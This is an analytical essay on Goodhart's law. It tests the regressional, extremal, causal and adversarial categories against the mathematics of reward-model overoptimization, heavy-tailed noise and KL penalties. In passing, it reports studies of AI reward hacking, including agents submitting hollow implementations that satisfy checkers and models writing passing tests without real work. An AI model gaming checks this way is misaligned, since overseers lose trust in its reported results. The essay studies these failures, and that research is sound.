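# Testing the four Goodhart categories against observed proxy failures in machine learning

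## What are the four Goodhart categories, and what would test them?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its connection with what it measures once people use it for control. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Most people know a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits this wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *'Improving ratings'* (1997) was about the auditing of British universities.

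The name "Goodhart's law" now covers several kinds of failure, including some that neither Goodhart nor the social scientist Donald Campbell had in mind. Manheim distinguishes between the two men's concerns. Campbell, who seems to have raised his first, was concerned with people who exploit the measures used to judge them. Goodhart's concern was about inference, since a relationship that an economist estimates under one set of rules may not hold when the rules change.

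All four Goodhart categories involve a goal, G, which is what somebody cares about, and a proxy, M, which is what they can measure and therefore optimize. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimizing the proxy weakens or destroys its link with the goal. In December 2017, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in a blog post that at least four mechanisms produce such effects: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) then gave the mechanisms simple mathematical models and split three of the four into subtypes. People in machine learning now use the four names freely, but it is unclear whether the names are useful for anything beyond sorting failures.

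### Selecting on the proxy

MIRI's *New paper*, its announcement of the 2018 article, uses basketball to illustrate all four categories. Height correlates with basketball skill and also helps players perform, so a coach who cannot measure skill might pick players by height.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high proxy also selects for the error in it. The model is M = G + noise, where M is the proxy, G is the goal, and the noise is normally distributed. For example, a coach who selects very tall people will get players who are better than average at basketball, but not by as much as their height would suggest, because some of their extra height doesn't come with extra skill. In MIRI's version of this example, the best player is only 6 feet 3 inches, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good.

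Garrabrant's earlier post *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, which did not yet include the causal category, gives a numerical example of the model in which the goal and the noise both have mean 0 and variance 1. A candidate who scores 4 on the proxy has an expected goal value of 2, because the goal and the noise vary equally and so each accounts for half the score on average. A candidate who scores 6 has an expected goal value of 3. Harder selection therefore still raises the expected goal value, but only by half as much as it raises the proxy score, and the gap between the two grows in proportion to the score. The winner's curse is the same effect described for the chosen option, whose score overstates its value because it was chosen for that score. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the effects, since no inexact measure avoids it. Garrabrant had also called it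 by far the most benign, and it is mild enough that some critics would not count it under Goodhart's law at all.

In extremal Goodhart, the coach learned how height relates to skill by watching people of fairly ordinary height, but strong selection leads to people who are unlike any of them. MIRI's example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches. A pituitary disorder made him that tall, and he needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet.

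This failure can happen in two ways. In the first, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, the same relationship holds everywhere, but the coach's model of it is too simple. They write M = G(s) + G′(s), where s is a state of the world and the second term can be read as the error introduced by the simplification. That error is small in the region the coach has observed and larger elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that skill equals h − 0.03h², where h is inches above average height. Among people within four inches of the average, the squared term stays below half a point, so a straight line fits well. But skill peaks about 17 inches above average, and at Wadlow's height, about 37 inches above average, it is negative. The corresponding mistake in machine learning is underfitting, for instance when someone fits a low-degree polynomial because the higher terms hardly matter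 in the available data.

The other way is a change of regime, where the relationship between the proxy and the goal differs between regions. The model is G = M + x up to some boundary a, and G = M + y beyond it. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what the gauge was designed for, and the relation between altitude and wind speed changes above the atmospheric boundary layer. Wadlow probably belongs here, since disease rather than ordinary growth produced his height. If x and y are constants and y is smaller, the model implies only that the goal drops once at the boundary and then rises with the proxy again.

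*The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* gives two harsher examples. In the first, the proxy is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, with all values equally likely, and the goal equals the proxy except at 1,000, where the goal is zero. The correlation across all 1,001 values is about 0.99, yet choosing the highest proxy value gives the worst possible result. In the second, the proxy and goal are correlated normal variables, restricted to points inside a large circle. Drawing a few points and keeping the one with the highest proxy value gives a good result on the goal, and more draws improve it until they reach the edge of the circle. The highest possible proxy value is at a point on that edge where the goal is zero, so the shape of the boundary determines the result there, rather than the correlation.

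### Intervening on the proxy

In every case so far, the coach only selects from existing people. Causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene and raise the proxy in a way that does not raise the goal. In MIRI's example, basketball ability is now the proxy and height is the goal. A person who wants to be taller notices that tall people are good at basketball, and takes up basketball.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places to intervene. One is a shared cause of the proxy and the goal. For example, two school tests may correlate partly because both reward a general knack for taking tests. If a teacher drills that knack, scores can rise on both. But once every pupil has it, any remaining correlation between the tests comes from other factors and is likely to be weaker. Pupils need not be worse off than before the drilling, but further drilling or selection on the score achieves less.

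Another place to intervene is an intermediary, a variable on the causal chain from the goal to the proxy. The person who plays basketball to grow taller is arguably doing this. If tall people get picked for teams, and people on teams practice, then practice lies between height (the goal) and skill (the proxy). Practicing improves skill without increasing height. In the formal model, fixing the intermediary makes the goal and the proxy independent.

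The remaining case is metric manipulation, where someone changes the proxy directly. For example, a teacher alters the grades, or a coach gives players thick-soled shoes before their height is measured.

These failures can happen even when the optimizer understands the original relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills. Enough windmills in one area change the wind, and the earlier relationship no longer holds. A coach who wrongly believes that height produces skill, when some third factor produces both, has made a causal mistake. But if the coach only selects players by height, Manheim and Garrabrant class the result as regressional or extremal. The category therefore depends on what the optimizer does as well as on the causal diagram.

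### Adding a second agent

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goal. If that agent knows that others are optimizing a proxy M, and its goal competes with theirs for the same resources, it gains by making high values of M coincide with high values of what it wants. For example, aspiring NBA players might lie about their height. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* gives the example of a programmer who is paid by the line of code and writes a script to generate useless lines in order to slack off.

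The 2018 paper divides this category in two. In adversarial misalignment, the agent acts first, knowing which proxy the other party (the "regulator") will select on. The model defines the regulator's proxy as M_R = G_R + X and the agent's as M_A = G_A · X, where X is the part of the regulator's proxy unrelated to the regulator's goal. If X averages zero, M_A and the agent's goal are uncorrelated over all states. But the regulator keeps only states with a high M_R, and those tend to have a high X. When X is positive, a high M_A means a high G_A. So if the agent has already filled the pool with high-M_A states, the regulator's selection leaves states that also tend to have a high G_A, as the agent wanted. For example, a players' representative who fills the draft with tall, lucrative, unskilled clients is doing roughly this.

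The other subtype is the cobra effect, in which the regulator pays for the proxy, so the agent's new goal is its old goal plus M_R. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and that people began breeding them. In the normal version, the agent manipulates a cause of the proxy that the regulator had ignored. For example, players paid by the inch will stretch before they are measured. In the non-causal version, the agent only selects, without manipulating anything. Scouts paid by the inch will bring in taller and taller recruits, which worsens the regressional error or causes the extremal one.

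The adversarial category fits oddly with the other three because it describes who breaks the link between the measure and the goal, while regressional, extremal and causal describe how the link breaks. In Manheim and Garrabrant's paper, the agent always works through one of those three, and they say that the forms often occur together. Evidence that somebody gamed a measure is therefore not evidence against the failure also being extremal.

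### Proxies in machine learning

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer from a language model, so developers train against a proxy built from human annotations, labels by other AI systems, or programs that check answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) writes the true objective as r*(x, y), the real worth of output y for prompt x, which no one observes. Training can go wrong when the proxy ranks outputs in a different order from r*.

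The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge outputs, usually by saying which of two they prefer, and developers train a reward model to predict those judgments. They then adjust the language model, step by step, toward outputs that the reward model scores highly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses that the target is therefore a learned imitation of human judgment rather than human judgment itself.

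Best-of-n is a simpler way to optimize the same proxy. The language model generates n outputs, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This is almost purely selection, because the model itself doesn't change. Reinforcement learning changes the model, and it is not obvious whether that counts as selecting among behaviors or intervening to produce them. The causal category applies only if it counts as intervening.

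Experimenters also need a common scale for how strongly each method has optimized, and they often use KL divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the optimized model to its probability under the original, averaged over the optimized model's outputs. It is zero when nothing has changed. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n if there are no ties in the scores, which grows slowly, from about 1.8 for the best of 16 outputs to 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

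To address the problem of measuring the goal, Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. This let them compare the proxy score with a stand-in for the true goal. Overoptimization is the point where the proxy score is still rising but the gold score has stopped rising. *The Veto Variable* notes that the gold model is itself synthetic, which weakens any inference from these experiments to deployed systems.

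### Labels, explanations and predictions

Suppose a team drafts purely on height and has a terrible season. A commentator who calls this "regressional Goodhart" has labeled the failure but not explained it. To explain it, the commentator would have to rule out the other three categories by showing that height predicted skill among the draftees about as well as it always had (so not extremal), that nobody had done anything to raise the players' heights (so not causal), and that the team took its own measurements (so probably not adversarial). To predict the failure, the commentator would have to estimate before the draft roughly how far the players' skill would fall short of what their height suggested.

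Goodhart labels are easy to apply, but they can overlap. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), a paper on catching AI agents that cheat on tasks, classifies 2,243 recorded agent runs with hollow implementations as extremal Goodhart because they satisfy the checking program "to the point of pathology". Its general example of extremal Goodhart is trivial tests that run the code without checking its logic. Its example of causal Goodhart is a language model that writes passing tests without the development effort that normally goes with them. The same test file could fit both descriptions. The labels may be adequate for a detection paper, but they don't identify which mechanism was at work or which remedy would have helped.

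Testing whether a category explains or predicts anything requires a measure of the goal that is independent of the proxy, and such a measure is hard to get. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes legal reasoning models trained on a reward for surface features of their answers. Accuracy fell on all 16 tasks, reaching zero on nine of them. The researchers had also designed a diagnostic score to catch this kind of surface optimization. Before training, the score ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 across both right and wrong answers. After training, almost every answer was wrong, but almost every answer scored near 0.99. The diagnostic shared features with the reward, so training on the reward made both unreliable.

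A test also needs a prediction that distinguishes one category from the others. Suppose answer length correlates with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. The reward model may learn to favor length, and optimization then yields longer answers that are no better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton count this as causal Goodhart but expect it to look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments. If so, we cannot distinguish the two from the curves they plot. They also do not expect their results to capture any adversarial effects, because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy.

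A test must also have some possible result that would count against the category. "Extremal" has the most trouble meeting this requirement, because any downturn in the goal can be explained afterwards as a change of regime. The claim can be tested only if someone says beforehand where the boundary between regimes lies. Similarly, testing "adversarial" requires evidence of the agent's goal that is independent of the failure the category is supposed to explain.

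When read with these demands in mind, the definitions seem to give different predictions. The table lists those predictions beside the remedies in Garrabrant's 2017 post.

| Category | Expected pattern | Result that would count against it | Garrabrant's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The goal keeps rising with the proxy, and falls short by an amount that follows from the noise | The goal falls under stronger selection, although large errors are rare | Still take the highest proxy value; look for a tighter proxy; estimate the true value with a second measure whose errors are independent |
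| Extremal | The goal rises under mild optimization, then stalls or drops as the proxy leaves the range of earlier data | The proxy is as accurate outside that range as inside it | Stop at a high but not extreme proxy value, through quantilization or regularization |
| Causal | At equal proxy values, the goal is lower where someone forced the proxy up than where someone merely found it high | Forced and found cases do equally well | Select instead of intervening; check that the proxy causes the goal before pushing on it |
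| Adversarial | The link weakens once an agent with another goal learns what the proxy is | The same failure appears when no agent knows the proxy or stands to gain | Keep the proxy secret; or use one so simple, and optimize it so hard, that adversaries have little room |

The regressional row depends on the kind of noise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether over-optimizing is useless or harmful depends on how common very large errors are, so a falling goal is evidence against the category only where such errors are rare. Among the remedies, the second measure with independent errors is already available to machine learning researchers who hold back data for testing. Quantilization means choosing at random from the top fraction of a trusted set of options, such as the best 1%, instead of taking the single highest scorer.

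Causal Goodhart allows the cleanest experiment of the four. Garrabrant distinguishes it from the others because it disappears when one samples a world with a high proxy value instead of creating one. Comparing the two works for metric manipulation and intermediaries, but not for interventions on a shared cause, which may well raise the goal too. For those, the test is whether the correlation between proxy and goal weakens afterwards.

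Garrabrant later suggested a rough order in which regressional effects appear at the lowest levels of optimization, followed by causal, extremal and adversarial ones. An experiment that increased optimization pressure in steps could contradict this order.

Garrabrant and Manheim had different expectations about the causal category. Garrabrant wrote in 2017 that he could not think of a good AI example, and that AI systems could easily avoid causal errors in the few settings where they might arise. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, a post that followed their joint paper, Manheim wrote that he thought caution could handle regressional and extremal effects. This meant limiting how hard the system optimizes, letting people correct the metric as they go, and checking against outside evidence before moving into unfamiliar territory. He was more worried about causal mistakes, because statistical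 methods recover causal structure poorly even from randomized trials. He expected these mistakes to appear when AI systems were fully deployed rather than in limited tests, where humans have usually chosen the available actions with the causal structure in mind. He also gave a possible counterexample that he had heard secondhand. OpenAI had reportedly given a reinforcement learning system a web browser and a mouse during development, and among the odd results, if he remembered correctly, the entire system crashed.

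## Can the categories be stated mathematically?

In *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, a candidate who scored 4 on the proxy had an expected goal value of 2. That halving is one case of a formula that holds whenever the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed.

### Normal noise

Suppose that M = G + noise and that both parts average zero. Because the noise is independent of the goal, the covariance of G and M is just Var(G), while the variance of M is Var(G) + Var(noise). Let k = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)). The quantity G − kM then has zero covariance with M, since Var(G) − k·Var(M) = 0. For jointly normal variables zero covariance implies independence, so G − kM averages zero at every value of M. This gives

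E[G | M = m] = m · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)),

where the left-hand side is the expected goal among candidates who score exactly m.

For example, let the goal have variance 1 and the noise variance 3. Then k is 1/4, and the proxy has a standard deviation of 2. The best of 16 random candidates scores about 3.5 on average, with an expected goal value of about 0.9. The best of 1,000 scores about 6.5, with an expected goal value of about 1.6. The gap between score and goal grows from 2.6 to 4.9, so anyone who takes the scores at face value will be more disappointed. But the expected goal value nearly doubles. Since k is positive whatever the variances are, stronger selection never lowers the expected goal value in this model.

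El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that with normal noise, the correlation between the proxy M and the goal G among the top fraction α of scorers goes to zero as α shrinks, though very slowly. Nearly all of these scorers sit just above the cutoff, so their proxy scores hardly differ, while their goal values still do. The correlation among selected candidates can therefore fall close to zero even when stricter selection still improves the goal value.

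### Heavy-tailed noise

Changing the shape of the noise is enough to produce a decline. Suppose the goal is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and half of all answers are right. An answer with a score of m is either right with noise m − 1 or wrong with noise m. The expected goal at m therefore depends on how common noise of m − 1 is relative to noise of m.

Under a normal distribution, that ratio grows without limit as m increases. Very large noise is so rare that a wrong answer has almost no chance of getting the extra unit it needs, which makes a very high score strong evidence of a right answer. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, the ratio grows at first and then shrinks back toward 1. Far out in the tail, noise of 100 is nearly as common as noise of 99, so a score of 100 is hardly any evidence either way.

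The table gives the expected goal at several scores for three kinds of noise, each with a variance of 3. Laplace noise has tails that fall off exponentially. Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom is heavy-tailed.

| Noise | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Laplace | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Student's t | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

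In the last row, the expected goal peaks at about 0.76 near m = 2.3 and then falls back toward 0.5, its value with no selection. The regime does not change anywhere in that row, because the goal, the noise distribution and the formula M = G + noise are the same at every score.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, proved a general version for goals with an upper and a lower limit. The outcome depends on how steeply the logarithm of the noise density falls far out in the tail. If it falls ever more steeply, as with normal noise, the expected goal approaches its maximum. If the slope settles at a constant, as with Laplace noise, the expected goal levels off above its starting average. If the slope flattens toward zero, the expected goal returns to its starting average. They also simulated best-of-n with up to 512 draws. Under Student's t noise with 6 or fewer degrees of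 freedom, the goal turned down at all six correlation levels they tried. With 30 degrees of freedom, the goal was still rising at 512 draws, although the theorem implies that it must eventually fall. A best-of-n curve that is still rising is therefore poor evidence that the noise is light-tailed.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's distinction between useless and harmful over-optimization comes from the same mathematics. They call Goodhart's law weak when the correlation between score and goal among top scorers goes to zero, and strong when it becomes negative. With a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and exponential noise, the correlation is exactly zero beyond a certain cutoff, and raising the cutoff further doesn't change the expected goal value. With power-law noise, the correlation becomes negative because noise that exceeds a high threshold tends to do so by an amount proportional to the threshold.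 A candidate with a low goal value needs more noise to clear the cutoff, so it tends to clear it by more. For example, if the noise density falls as x^−β with β = 3.5 and the cutoff is 10, candidates with a goal value of 0 who make the cut have an average score of about 16.7, against 16 for those with a goal value of 1. The highest scores then belong disproportionately to the worse candidates.

The tail of the goal matters too. If both the goal and the noise follow power laws and the goal has the thicker tail, an extreme score usually reflects an extreme goal value, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation among top scorers approaches 1. If the noise has the thicker tail, harm can still be absent until selection is very strong. In one case they plot, it begins only when selection keeps about one candidate in four million. In their numerical results for log-normal noise, the goal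 rises, falls and then rises again to a new high, but they warn that the computation may be unreliable. Log-normal noise is heavy-tailed, so the theorem of Gui and colleagues implies that any second rise must be temporary.

### How far independent noise can lower the goal

In all these cases the goal falls back to its starting average and no further. This is true of independent noise in general. The chance that a candidate clears a cutoff m is the chance that its noise exceeds m − G, and that chance can only stay the same or increase as G increases. Selection therefore never favors low goal values over high ones, so

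E[G | M ≥ m] ≥ E[G]

for every cutoff and every noise distribution. The same argument covers best-of-n, because a candidate's chance of winning rises with its score. It also holds if someone rescales the proxy in any way that keeps the ranking, since selection depends only on the ranking.

The inequality holds for the average of all candidates at or above a cutoff, but it can fail for those with one exact score. For example, suppose the noise is usually 0 but occasionally 10, and the goal is 0 or 1. Candidates who score exactly 10 all have a goal value of 0, while those who score 11 all have a goal value of 1. The average goal value among candidates who score 10 or above is still no lower than the average among all candidates.

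If selection on a high proxy pushes the expected goal below its starting average, the error cannot be independent of the goal. An experimenter can check this without knowing anything about tails, using only the average goal value of unselected outputs and enough data to rule out chance. A goal that declines but stays above its starting average is less informative, because either heavy-tailed independent error or some form of dependence could cause the decline.

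Gui and colleagues found one case in which the highest-scored answers were correct less often than answers overall, which independent noise could not have caused, however heavy its tail. They had a language model write 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems and scored them with four reward models. When one of these, Tulu, was given the answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at the best of 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at the best of 256. The top 1% of answers by score were correct about 3 percentage points less often than all answers. When Tulu was given the questions as well, there was no statistically supported downturn.

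### Kullback–Leibler penalties

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually train the model to maximize its expected proxy score minus a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from the original model, rather than setting a cutoff. They hope that a model close to the original will stay in the region where the reward model is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the penalty doesn't guarantee this when the proxy score is heavy-tailed.

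Their proof constructs a model that raises the expected score while incurring little penalty. They start with the original model, choose a very high score t, and raise the probability of outputs scoring above t to c/t. These outputs then add at least c to the expected score. If their original probability was p, the KL divergence from the original model is about (c/t) · log(1/p). With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases.

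For example, let c = 10 and p = 1/t³. At t = 1,000, the new model produces an extreme output 1% of the time, and the divergence is about 0.15. At t = 1,000,000, the rate falls to 0.001% and the divergence to about 0.0003. The expected score rises by at least about 10 in both cases. If p were e^−t instead, the divergence would stay close to 10 however large t became.

Such a model behaves almost exactly like the original, so if the goal is light-tailed, its average barely changes, however high the proxy score. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, meaning that the goal ends up no better than it would without optimization, not that it ends up terrible. They prove this without assuming independence, but they prove only that such models exist and do well on the penalized objective. Training may not find them, and they think it more likely that the score and the divergence would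 grow together.

When the error is independent and has a light enough tail, such as a normal distribution's, and the goal has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the expected goal indefinitely. They found the same contrast between light and heavy tails for selection above a cutoff, so it is not specific to KL divergence. With a heavy-tailed error, a very large sum of goal and error usually comes from one enormous term rather than two fairly large ones. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, that term is nearly always the error, and the goal keeps its ordinary distribution.

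#### Do reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normally distributed for the Pythia model on random tokens and for Starling on the written texts. The distribution of Starling's scores on random tokens was ambiguous.

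Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one they found would do little to defeat a KL penalty. A model that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13, roughly that of best-of-n with n at 1.7 million, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03.

These measurements are of the score, but the theorems about independent noise concern the error in the score. A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error, because heavy tails in the error would otherwise have to cancel against heavy tails in the goal. The search also covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. Still, later work found something similar. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that common open reward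 models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and they had to create heavy tails artificially for their experiment.

The researchers made the proxy scores heavy-tailed by raising the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. A stronger reward model that was not used in training supplied the gold score. Under a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed when the proxy was heavy-tailed, while the proxy score generally kept rising. A Rényi penalty, which penalizes large increases in the probability of a few outputs more heavily, largely prevented the collapse. Raising scores to a power this way does not change their ranking, so best-of-n would have picked the same outputs before and after. Heavy tails can therefore affect a method that averages scores in ways they cannot affect one that only ranks them. The experiment is good evidence that heavy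 tails can cause a collapse in training, but not that they cause the collapses people see with ordinary reward models.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses "heavy tail" in a different sense, so its findings don't necessarily conflict with the results above. It estimated tails separately for 500 prompts and found everything from light to heavy. But it had rescaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1, and it calls a tail "heavy" when many responses score close to the maximum. A reward model could be heavy-tailed in this sense and have no extreme scores.

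Kwa and colleagues point out that if real reward models have light tails, independent noise cannot explain why the gold score fell under heavy optimization in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments. They favor the explanation that the error depends on the goal, for instance because outputs with large errors have features that people dislike. They also say that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

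### Errors that depend on the goal

Noise that depends on the goal can do a lot of damage even when it is normal. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the goal is normal with variance 1. The proxy is perfectly accurate for goal values outside the range from −1 to 1, and has normal noise with variance 4 inside it. The noise averages zero at every goal value, so the proxy is unbiased. But only candidates inside the range can score above their goal value, and at very high scores they far outnumber the candidates whose goal value is that high. As the score rises, the expected goal value therefore approaches 1, the top of the noisy range, even though the goal has no upper limit. This is because a noisy candidate with a higher goal value needs a smaller error to reach the same score, which at very high scores favors the candidates closest to 1. Kwa and colleagues instead give the limit as zero.

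Gui and colleagues prove more generally that, when noise is normal and its spread varies with a bounded goal, the top scorer comes from whichever goal value has the widest spread of errors as the number of draws grows. If that value is below average, best-of-n ends up worse than picking at random. In one set of simulations, they made the spread largest for bad candidates, and best-of-n fell below random selection within 512 draws. In one of the failing cases, the proxy still ranked pairs of candidates correctly 83% of the time, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

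Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, apply this idea to questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose that right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more, and that both are normal. With a few draws, the higher average wins. With many, the wider spread wins, and accuracy goes to zero. They estimate that the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about

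n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, c stands for correct and w for wrong. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n* is about 7. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, it is about 3,000. Small differences in spread can therefore decide whether anyone ever sees the decline.

They also used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct responses had higher average scores, and the scores of incorrect ones often had larger variance. This is the combination the formula requires, and it supports the explanation Kwa and colleagues prefer. It is weaker evidence about very large n, because a larger overall variance doesn't guarantee a thicker upper tail unless the scores are close to normal.

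El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worst case in which the noise averages zero and has the same variance at every goal value, but has a thicker tail where the goal is worse. The expected goal then falls without limit as selection gets stricter. Checking the average and variance of the error would not reveal this.

#### When a lighter tail seems to make things worse

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, set out to drop the assumption of independence altogether. They begin with a goal and an error that are jointly normal with covariance c. For a high cutoff m, the expected goal is then approximately

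m · (Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(error) + 2c).

With c = 0, this is the earlier formula. If the variances are 4 and 1, the multiplier is 0.8 when c = 0, 0.71 when c = 1, and 1 when c = −1. A negative covariance helps because a good candidate must then overcome an unfavorable error to reach the same score. They conclude that dependence does not change the kind of Goodhart effect when the goal and the error are both light-tailed. This is true of jointly normal variables, where the relationship is always a straight line, but not in general, because the examples with uneven spread are also light-tailed.

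The second case has a heavy-tailed error. The goal follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and candidates with low goal values tend to have large errors. Across all candidates, the error follows a power law with exponent b and minimum η. As the cutoff m rises, the expected goal falls toward zero, its lowest possible value, roughly as (η/m)^(b−1). A larger b means a lighter tail, so the goal falls faster when the tail is lighter, the opposite of what one would expect from the independent case.

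The result depends on whether one measures optimization by the cutoff or by the fraction of candidates kept. Let η = 1 and the cutoff be 100. With b = 3, about one candidate in 10,000 clears the cutoff, and the expected goal is about 0.0001. With b = 4, only one in a million clears it, and the expected goal is about 0.000001. Keeping one in a million when b = 3 requires a cutoff of 1,000, and the expected goal is then also about 0.000001. Once selection is extreme, the expected goal in this example depends on the fraction kept and not on b, so all the harm comes from the dependence between the goal and the error.

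#### Two meanings of "weak" and "strong"

El-Mhamdi wrote both papers, with different coauthors, but they define "weak" and "strong" differently. The 2024 paper defines them by the correlation among top scorers. The 2025 paper defines them mainly by the expected goal, which goes to its minimum in the strong case and stays below some level short of its maximum in the weak case. It also adds "benign" for cases where the correlation vanishes but the goal still goes to its maximum. The table applies both sets of definitions to the same cases.

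| Case | Expected goal under extreme selection | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal goal, independent normal noise | Rises without limit | Very weak | Benign |
| Goal between 0 and 1, independent exponential noise | Levels off above its starting average | Weak | Weak |
| Goal between 0 and 1, independent power-law noise | Rises, then returns to its starting average | Strong | Weak |
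| Noise with a thicker tail where the goal is worse | Falls without limit | Infinite | Strong |

Kwa and colleagues also call the case in the third row catastrophic. If the noise is independent, the goal cannot end up far below where it began, though a reader could easily assume it does on hearing that heavy-tailed noise causes "strong" Goodhart effects.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use the theorems to argue that the strong regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, and that developers therefore need to limit optimization. They reason that a proxy leaves many aspects of human preferences unconstrained, so the error can grow in many directions and is unlikely to have a thinner tail than the goal. But they also hold that nobody can know the tail of the error, because nobody can write down the goal. If so, the theorems don't establish which regime is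 the default. The case for caution then has to rest on not knowing where the turning point is, which is a reasonable but weaker argument.

### What became of the four categories?

These theorems classify cases by the tails of the goal and the error and by the dependence between the two, rather than as regressional, extremal, causal or adversarial. The first two categories fit this scheme, but imperfectly.

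Anyone can write any proxy as M = G + error by defining the error as the difference between M and G, so the equation excludes nothing without an assumption about the error. An independent error gives the regressional category. An error that depends on the situation gives something like Manheim and Garrabrant's model insufficiency, where a simplification does little harm in familiar situations and much more in unfamiliar ones. This suggests a neat boundary between the regressional category, where errors are independent, and the extremal category, where they are dependent.

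Heavy-tailed independent noise makes the regressional and extremal categories hard to separate. Such noise fits the regressional model except that it isn't normal, but the link between proxy and goal holds at ordinary scores and disappears at extreme ones, as in the usual description of extremal Goodhart. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* defines the extremal category as the case where more optimization gives worse results past some threshold. The Student's t row in the first table is extremal by that definition but regressional by its mechanism. Regressional seems the better label, because the only thing that goes wrong is selection on independent error. If so, a rise followed by a fall in the goal is not enough to identify an extremal failure.

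An extremal failure also needs no randomness. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes a decision-maker who fits a model of the wrong shape to noiseless data spread evenly over all the available treatments. The model can be accurate on average but badly wrong at the edge of the range, where the treatment it ranks highest lies. It predicts a large gain from that treatment, but the real gain is zero. More data of the same kind would not correct this error, although it would reduce error caused by ordinary noise.

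If someone only selects from a fixed pool, one formalism does cover both categories. Gui and colleagues rank outputs by proxy score from 0 to 1 and write Q(u) for the average goal value at rank u. The expected goal under best-of-n is then

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

The weight n·uⁿ⁻¹ moves toward the top ranks as n grows, and at n = 64 about half of it lies in the top 1%. V(n) provably has no more turning points than Q, so any decline in best-of-n must come from a decline in Q near the top. Q completely determines how selection will turn out, but it doesn't identify the cause of a decline, because noise and a misfitted model can produce the same Q.

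The causal category can't be defined from the joint distribution of the goal G and the proxy M alone. Suppose that in one world the goal causes the proxy, so G is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and M is G plus independent noise with variance 1. In another world the proxy causes the goal, so M is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, and G is M/2 plus independent noise with variance 1/2. G and M have the same joint distribution in both worlds, so a candidate found with a proxy score of 4 has an expected goal value of 2 in either one. If someone forces the score to 4, the expected goal value is still 2 in the second world, but it is 0 in the first. Statements about tails or correlations can't distinguish these worlds, which requires a causal graph or an experiment that intervenes.

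The theorems above also leave out the second agent of the adversarial category. In them, the error distribution stays the same whichever proxy someone announces and however hard they select on it. An adversary changes that distribution in response, perhaps by making large errors common where the selector will look. A model of this has to specify what the adversary wants, what it knows and what it can change. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave malicious players to future work and describe the 2018 taxonomy as useful but not a full formalization.

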